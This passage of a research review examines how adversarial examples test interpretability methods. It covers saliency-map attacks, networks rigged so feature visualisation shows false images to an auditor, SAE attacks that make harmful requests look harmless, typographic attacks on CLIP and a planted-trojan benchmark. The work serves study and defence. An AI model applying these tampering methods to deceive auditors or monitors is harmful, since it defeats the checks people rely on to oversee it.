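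Robust networks also tend to score better on automated measures of interpretability. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2019) matched units to visual concepts and found that, in ordinary networks, far fewer units matched a concept when the images were adversarial. Units in adversarially trained networks were more consistent. *Improving Interpretability via Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity* (2022) reports that penalising large gradients improves interpretability scores about as much as adversarial training does. This result fits Srinivas and colleagues' explanation.

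### Circuits in a robust language model

Someone who understands every unit may still not know how the units combine to produce an answer. Interpretability researchers therefore look for circuits, which are parts of the network, made up of components and their connections, that are enough to reproduce a particular behaviour. A smaller circuit should be easier to work through.

Elimadi measured circuits in two copies of GPT-2 Small, one ordinary and one robust. A sparse autoencoder's error differed by 2.65% between them. GPT-2 Small is a language model, so the results do not apply directly to vision. The main task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Both copies gave the right name more than 99% of the time, so a difference in ability cannot explain a difference in their circuits.

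The model has 32,491 connections between its components. Elimadi ranked them by their estimated effect on the answer and kept the top k. All other connections received the values they would have if the names in the sentence were swapped. The faithfulness of the resulting circuit is

F(k) = (Y_circuit − Y_swapped) / (Y_full − Y_swapped),

where Y is the score of the correct name minus the score of the wrong one. If Y is 3 for the full model, −3 with the names swapped and 2.1 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 5.1/6, or 85%. Elimadi treats anything below 85% as too incomplete to count as a circuit.

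| Faithfulness required | Connections, ordinary copy | Connections, robust copy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The robust copy had simpler representations by several measures, including 26% fewer active SAE features at the relevant words. Its circuit was smaller than the ordinary copy's at 90% faithfulness and above, but no smaller at 85%, and at 70% the ordinary copy needed fewer connections. Simpler representations therefore don't reliably indicate a smaller circuit.

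The size of the advantage depends on the thresholds. With 2,000 connections the ordinary copy reached 89%, just short of the 90% threshold, so a slightly lower one would have halved the fourfold difference. The robust copy reached 97% with 2,000 connections but fell to 92% with 4,000, because some of the added connections worked against the correct answer. If a circuit has to stay above 95% as it grows, the robust copy needs 8,000 connections and the ordinary one 16,000, a twofold difference instead of an eightfold one.

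The direction of the result is better supported. All four robust copies that passed Elimadi's checks needed fewer connections than the ordinary copy at 90% and 95%, and so did a robust copy in a second pair trained on different text. But Elimadi trained only one ordinary copy on each collection of text and did not measure how much circuit size varies between training runs. The number of connections is also only a proxy for how hard a circuit is to interpret. A circuit with 2,000 connections, about 6% of the network, is still a lot for a person to work through.

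### Lower accuracy and different features

In Tsipras and colleagues' simplified task, some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. They proved that if the strong value matches the class with probability p, a classifier with an error rate of e on unaltered inputs has a robust accuracy of at most

e × p / (1 − p)

against an attacker who can reverse the weak values. With p = 0.95, a classifier that is right 99% of the time can be right at most 19% of the time under attack. The theorem depends on the lack of a strong value that is always correct, and photographs may well contain better evidence than that. Existing robust networks do lose accuracy, though. In Ganz and colleagues' comparison, adversarial training cost between 7 and 11 percentage points. Elimadi's robust copy of GPT-2 kept its ability to choose the right name, but on a task about which years come later its score fell from 0.67 to 0.44.

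More training data may reduce the accuracy lost to adversarial training, but the evidence is mixed. Han and colleagues found that adversarial training clearly lowered accuracy on their smaller medical datasets and lowered it less on a set of 191,027 chest X-rays. With dual normalisation, the difference from ordinary training was no longer significant. On X-rays from another source, however, the robust network was still slightly worse for some conditions. Tsipras and colleagues saw the opposite trend. Adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered images when there were few training images, especially of handwritten digits, and reduced it when they used the full datasets. Adversarial training also takes longer than ordinary training.

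The clear features of a robust network may also be of little help in understanding the ordinary networks that people actually use. Tsipras and colleagues argue that the two kinds of training lead to fundamentally different features. In their simplified task, the robust classifier relies entirely on the strong value and the accurate one can ignore it, so a correct explanation of the robust classifier would be wrong for the accurate one. Robust networks can also disagree with one another, as four of them did in the experiment where they classified the same pictures differently.

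Real networks probably overlap more than this, because ordinary training favours any useful feature, whether or not an attacker can reverse it. A clear visualisation from a robust network can therefore suggest what an ordinary network might be using, but someone still has to check this on the ordinary network. A hospital with an ordinary X-ray classifier could not rely on a robust network's visualisation to explain why its own classifier missed a tumour. It would have to use the robust network for the diagnosis as well, and accept any resulting loss of accuracy.

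## Adversarial examples as tests of interpretability methods

A hospital that uses a saliency map to explain a diagnosis needs a way to check the map, and adversarial examples provide two. An attacker can try to change the explanation without changing the diagnosis. Alternatively, a researcher can assume that an explanation is right, predict which change to an image should cause a particular error, and test the prediction.

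### Saliency maps that change while the label stays the same

In the simplest saliency map, the score of pixel value j is its share of the input gradient:

I(x)ⱼ = |∂S/∂xⱼ| / Σᵢ |∂S/∂xᵢ|,

where S is the logit of the predicted class. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for perturbations that change this map as much as possible without changing the label:

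maximise D(I(x), I(x + δ)), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) = f(x).

D measures the difference between two maps. One version of the attack lowers the scores of the pixels that mattered most, a second moves the map's centre of mass, and a third concentrates the scores in a region the attacker chooses. Each takes 300 small steps, much like PGD. A ReLU network has a constant gradient within each of its linear regions, which gives the attack no direction to follow, so the researchers calculated the steps on a smoothed copy of the network. The resulting images also worked on the original network.

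They tested 512 ImageNet pictures that the network classified correctly. Changes of up to 8 brightness levels left every label the same and hardly affected the network's confidence, but they shifted the maps to areas that a person would not consider important. For a picture of a trailer truck, the map's focus moved to a cloud above the truck. Two more elaborate kinds of map were also vulnerable, although integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients at several points between a reference image and the picture, was the hardest to change.

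Random changes of the same size also disturbed the maps, leaving on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in the top 1,000. This measure is strict, because a map can shift sideways by a pixel or two, look the same to a person, and still score badly. Unlike the attacks, random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact.

Explanations that identify the training images with the most influence on an answer also proved fragile. In a task with roses and sunflowers, only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five, on average, after a perturbation of 8 levels. In one case, the network became more confident that a picture showed a sunflower, but the training images identified as most influential changed from sunflowers to pink and red roses.

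### Whether the map or the network is at fault

Ghorbani and colleagues do not conclude that saliency maps are wrong. A saliency map measures how sensitive the network is to each pixel of a particular image. If perturbing the image changes that sensitivity, a correct map must change too.

For a small perturbation δ, the gradient changes by roughly Hδ, where H is the matrix of the score's second derivatives. In a linear classifier H is zero, so the gradient map is the same for every image and no attack can change it. Fragile maps therefore depend on a network's nonlinearity, while the linear explanation attributes adversarial examples to networks being nearly linear.

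Suppose a network's score for "truck" is the larger of two numbers, x₁ for wheels and x₂ for a windscreen. When x₁ is 0.51 and x₂ is 0.50, the score is 0.51 and all the saliency is on the wheels. An attacker changes each number by 0.01, so that x₁ is 0.50 and x₂ is 0.51. The score is still 0.51, but all the saliency is now on the windscreen. Both maps are correct, because in each picture a very small change affects the score only if it is made to the larger number. Neither map shows that the network scores trucks by whichever of the two features is clearer.

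Covering part of the picture would show this. With the wheels covered, the score falls from 0.51 to 0.50 in the original and stays at 0.51 in the altered picture. The wheels therefore matter about equally little in both, and the maps exaggerated the change. If the attack had made the network stop using the wheels, covering them would lower the score a lot in the original and not at all in the altered picture. Covered pictures are unusual inputs, though, so the cover itself may cause part of any drop. Researchers can also copy some of the network's activations for one picture into its processing of the other and measure the effect on the score.

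Training can make saliency maps more stable. In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019), adversarial training against input perturbations that alter the map made maps much more robust on MNIST, with little effect on accuracy. *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (2020) argues that an attack can hardly change the predicted label without also changing the explanation, if the difference between explanations is measured properly.

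### Networks built to mislead feature visualisation

A saliency map explains a single output, whereas feature visualisation is meant to show what one unit in the network responds to in general. The method generates an image that activates the unit as strongly as possible. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) attacked feature visualisation by altering the network instead of the image.

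They wanted a unit, A, that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualisation shows a donut. They started with an existing unit for feathers, F, and one for donuts, D. They then trained a small classifier, E, to output 1 for photographs and 0 for the images that arise during visualisation. The rest of the circuit amounts to

B = ReLU(D − kE), C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E)), A = B + C,

where k is a large constant, say 100. For a photograph of feathers, with F = 8, D = 1 and E = 1, B is 0 and C is 8, so A is 8, the same as F. During visualisation E is 0, which makes C zero and A equal to D, and the program draws a donut.

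The researchers gave every unit in the last layer of GoogLeNet (also called Inception-V1) a false visualisation in this way, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small modification, the visualisations could show any picture, such as the Mona Lisa. A second method needed no classifier, because visualisations produce much larger activations than photographs do. The researchers added units that are inactive for photographs and respond only to these extreme values. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then had nearly identical visualisations, and accuracy did not change.

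Both methods require control over the network. A company could use them to hide something from an auditor who relied on visualisations, although an auditor who examined the weights might notice the extra units. The visualisations are accurate in a narrow sense, since the donut does activate unit A strongly, but it is a mistake to assume that the unit responds to photographs in the same way.

That assumption is doubtful even for networks nobody has tampered with. Geirhos and colleagues compared GoogLeNet's activations for photographs with its activations for visualisations of the same class. They scaled similarity so that 1 is typical of two photographs of the same class and 0 is typical of photographs of different classes. Visualisations scored roughly 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third. So in most layers, the activations for a visualisation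 of "cat" were no more similar to those for a cat photograph than the activations for a pizza photograph were.

The researchers also proved that, without further knowledge of the network, the images that produce a unit's highest and lowest activation cannot guarantee even a correct guess about whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. For example, two units might respond most to the same picture of a donut and least to the same grey square, yet one might respond strongly to feathers and the other not at all. This is a worst-case result, and trained units may behave more regularly. Zimmermann and colleagues' participants did better than chance with synthetic images, as long as the new photographs produced extreme responses. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses, and other methods to confirm them.

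### Sparse autoencoders under attack

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) adds another possible source of error, because it is itself a trained network. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, attacked SAEs for language models. They changed one token (a word or part of a word) and measured how many of the most active SAE features two texts had in common:

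overlap = |top k features of text 1 ∩ top k features of text 2| / k.

In some attacks, the researchers tried to make a text's features as different as possible from the originals. In others, they tried to make the features resemble those of an unrelated text, for example to make a harmful request look harmless. They also tried to switch single features on or off. They tested Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models on four collections of short texts, with 200 pairs of texts for each combination of model, SAE and collection. In one example, replacing a single token doubled the overlap with the unrelated text's features. Most kinds of attack worked, and they did not notably change the language model's own activations.

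Comparing the activations helps show whether the SAE or the model is responsible. If the features change a lot while the activations barely change, the SAE's description has changed more than the model's computation. This can easily happen when an SAE keeps only its strongest features. For example, if it keeps only one, and two features score 0.51 and 0.50, a tiny change can reverse their ranking and produce a completely different description.

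However, Li and colleagues assume that changing one token changes the meaning of a text only slightly. In a text of 10 to 20 tokens, adding or removing "not" can reverse the meaning, and the features should then change. A pixel perturbation too faint for people to see would avoid this problem, and an attacker can adjust pixels much more finely than words. SAEs for vision models might therefore be at least as easy to mislead, but results from language models cannot establish that. In the vision experiments described earlier, researchers attacked a classifier or a robot's controller and then examined the SAE features. They did not try to change the features while keeping the model's output the same.

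### Errors predicted from a network's units

An explanation gets stronger support if someone can use it to predict an error nobody has seen yet. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, did this with a map of what a layer of GoogLeNet represents. They ran a million photographs through the network and recorded the activations at one random position in each. A program placed similar activations close together on a flat map, divided the map into cells and averaged the activations in each cell. For every cell, it then generated a picture that would produce activations similar to the average and estimated which class the average activations supported most.

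The researchers compared the cells that favour "great white shark" with those that favour "grey whale". One cell that favoured the shark was also strongly linked to balls, especially baseballs. They concluded that the network used the same detector for the red stitching on a baseball and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. If so, adding a baseball should make a whale look more like a shark to the network. When they pasted a small baseball into a picture of a grey whale, the label changed to "great white shark". With a larger one, it changed to "baseball". Similarly, adding part of a steam locomotive to a picture changed the label from "snorkel" to "scuba diver", apparently because the part resembles an air tank.

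They then tried ten such patches on 1,000 images each. The label changed to the predicted class in about two in five images, or half when they chose the best corner and size for each image. They also tried patches of random noise, to check that the original patches were not just hiding the image's subject. The classes in their examples were already similar, which probably made them easier to confuse. Some other comparisons yielded no working patch, and the researchers tested only one network. They acknowledge that patches made by optimisation work far more reliably.

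The atlas relies on feature visualisation, which Geirhos and colleagues later showed to be unreliable. But the baseball result does not depend on trusting the visualisations, because the hypothesis they suggested was tested on real photographs.

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, replaced the pictures with logical formulas. They used photographs in which people had marked every area that showed, for instance, water or a house. For each of 512 units in a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, a program searched for the combination of these concepts that best matched the areas where the unit was most active. It measured the match by intersection over union:

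IoU = (area where both the unit and the formula are on) / (area where at least one is on).

One unit, whose formula was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", contributed strongly to the label "swimming hole", so making the water blue should weaken that label. In an example picture it did, and the label changed to "grotto". Several other networks trained on the same photographs made the same mistake, which suggests they learned it from the data. Another unit responded to ice and igloos and contributed to the label "clean room". Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the label to "clean room", but not in all the other networks, so that association seems specific to the first one. The igloo worked fairly reliably at different sizes and positions, while a similar attack that changed "street" to "fire escape" was less reliable.

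Mu and Andreas selected these examples and did not report an overall success rate. Their formulas can evidently predict some errors, even though they describe the units only partly. With up to ten concepts per formula, the average IoU was 0.099, compared with 0.059 for a single concept. For example, if a unit is active at 100 positions, its formula is true at 120, and the two overlap at 20, the IoU is 20/200, or 0.10, and the formula misses 80 of the unit's 100 positions. A unit also counts as active only in the top 0.5% of its activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, criticise this restriction and search for separate formulas for lower ranges of activation.

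### Written labels on objects

The highest success rates come from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found units in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to written words connected with it. For example, a "finance" unit responds to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs. This suggested that writing dollar signs on a picture of a dog could make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank, and a test confirmed this.

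To measure how often this works, Goh and colleagues printed a short text in eight places on each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Before they added the text, a linear classifier trained on CLIP's activations labelled 74.2% of the pictures correctly. They found some of the texts by examining units and others by trying the names of ImageNet classes one by one.

| Text added | Predicted label | How the researchers found it | Success rate |
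|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | Examining units | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | Trying class names | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | Examining units | 46.5% |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | Examining units | 36.4% |

The texts covered about 7% to 8% of each picture, which could hide part of an object. Hiding a dog would not normally make a classifier choose "waste container" in particular, though, so the results support the predicted associations. However, "shark" worked better than two of the texts that came from examining units, so finding an effective attack does not require understanding the network. According to *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, labels handwritten with an ordinary pen and placed on real objects often work too.

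*SCAM* (2025) tested photographs of real objects with misleading labels and found that the labels still fool CLIP-type models and larger vision-language models. Text added by computer was as effective as real labels. Understanding how CLIP reads text can also help defend against these attacks. *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025) describes a defence that requires no retraining and improved results on labelled ImageNet pictures by up to 19.6%.

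### Adversarial patches that people can describe

Examining units can take a lot of work, and a network has thousands of them. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, used an attack to find the associations instead. Ordinary perturbations look like noise, so people can learn little from them. The researchers therefore adjusted the internal activations of an image generator, which tends to produce recognisable shapes and textures, and pasted its output into photographs as a patch. They looked for the adjustment δ that minimises

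E[ L(f(x with patch δ), t) ] + R(δ).

The first term is the average loss for the target class t over many photographs, positions and distortions, as in the stop-sign attacks. The second term, R, penalises fine-grained patterns. It can also penalise patches that look unrealistic, and patches that resemble the target class, because researchers would learn nothing new from a "fly" patch that shows a fly.

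A patch intended to make a ResNet-50 network label bees as flies contained coloured circles, whereas a patch made by adjusting pixels directly showed no recognisable object. The circles suggested that the network associates them with flies. To test this, the researchers pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The network's label changed from "bee", with 55% confidence, to "fly", with 97% confidence.

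This result is striking, but it comes from a single picture, and a traffic light also has a dark case and a distinctive outline. Pasting in grey circles, coloured squares and an unlit traffic light would show which of these properties matters. A natural photograph was still a good choice for the test, because a generated patch can contain faint patterns that affect the network more than the visible shapes do. Generated patches covering a sixteenth of the picture could be very effective, while photographs of the target class, shrunk to the same size, produced an average confidence of only 0.24% in that class. The patches evidently contain something that ordinary pictures of the target do not convey at that size.

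### Finding faults that researchers planted

Interpretability tools are hard to compare on an ordinary network because nobody knows the right explanation in advance. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, solved this by planting known faults, called trojans, in a ResNet-50. They poisoned a small part of its training data so that specific triggers would cause specific errors. They planted 12 trojans, four of each of three types.

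| Type of trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the picture | A smiley face makes any picture a "bullfrog" | 92.0% to 98.0% |
| Style applied to the whole picture | Jaguar markings make any picture a "vizsla", a breed of dog | 82.0% to 100% |
| Object already in the picture | A fork makes any picture a "cicada" | 30.8% to 42.8% |

Some of the patches and styles worked on only one class of picture, such as wallets. Planting the faults lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary images by 2.9 percentage points.

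The researchers first tested 16 tools that produce saliency maps. They gave each tool a picture containing a patch trigger and measured how well the map matched the patch's position. Most of the tools struggled to do better than an edge detector, which marks outlines without using the network. This is a poor result for tools meant to explain the network, though the measure may be a little unfair. If the network recognises a smiley-face patch by its eyes, a correct map would highlight only the eyes and so match the whole patch badly.

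In practice, someone searching for an unknown fault would not have a picture with the trigger in it. So the researchers also tested seven methods that generate images from the network alone, including feature visualisation and adversarial patches. They judged each method by whether its images helped people identify the trigger. The patches made with an image generator, as in the bee experiment, did best on average across the 12 trojans, but the researchers concluded that all the methods had much room for improvement. They added two new methods. One of them looks for natural pictures to paste in, because people often find generated images hard to describe.

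The benchmark is useful because a tool that cannot find a fault planted by researchers is unlikely to find a subtler one. Success would be weaker evidence than failure, because networks tend to learn trojans unusually strongly and the triggers were familiar objects and textures that most people can name. Many faults in ordinary networks may involve features that people have no name for.

### The case for combining the two fields

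These studies support the argument that interpretability and robustness researchers should work together. A tool that correctly shows how a network works should help someone break the network in a predictable way. Attacks also produce inputs that no test set contains, and these are the inputs people most need explained. The same training methods tend to improve both robustness and interpretability, since robust networks have clearer gradients. The argument is especially relevant to a model that misbehaves only on rare inputs. Ordinary tests would miss the problem, so someone would have to search for those inputs or for the part of the network responsible.

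Adversarial training and penalties on large gradients both limit how strongly a network responds to small changes in its input. That limit could produce clearer gradients and greater robustness separately, so these shared training methods are weaker evidence than they seem that one causes the other.

Attacks can also succeed without any insight into how the network works, as the "shark" attack on CLIP did. A successful attack is evidence of understanding only if the explanation came first and predicted the particular error.

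Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiments raise a more basic difficulty, because methods for finding faults that people can describe will miss errors caused by patterns that people cannot see. Supporters of combining the fields can reply that this is a reason to build robust networks, even though they are less accurate.

### Attacks that explain a particular failure

An attack explains a failure only if it identifies a property that people can describe, and changing that property in new images has the predicted result. The baseball meets this standard fairly well, because Carter and colleagues named the property in advance, tested similar patches on thousands of images and compared them with noise. The words on pictures shown to CLIP also meet it, and "trash" nearly always produced the predicted label. The blue water, the igloo and the traffic light are promising explanations but have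 been tested much less.

The best of these explanations attributes the whale's new label to a unit or direction that responds to both stitching and teeth, but even it doesn't explain why training produced such a detector. The network might have too few dimensions to represent the two separately, or separating them might not have helped in training, since baseballs rarely appear in pictures of whales.

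The attacks on saliency maps and SAEs have mainly shown that explanations can fail. Geirhos and colleagues know exactly why their altered networks mislead people, but only because they built the circuit responsible. Researchers likewise know what causes the errors in networks with planted trojans only because they planted the trojans themselves.

Faint pixel perturbations have revealed a good deal about networks in general, but they have explained the least about particular errors. Stevinson and colleagues could calculate the best perturbation in advance, but only for toy networks. When a network misclassified a panda as a gibbon, researchers had used the gradient to find a perturbation that worked, but the gradient did not show what the network detected in it.
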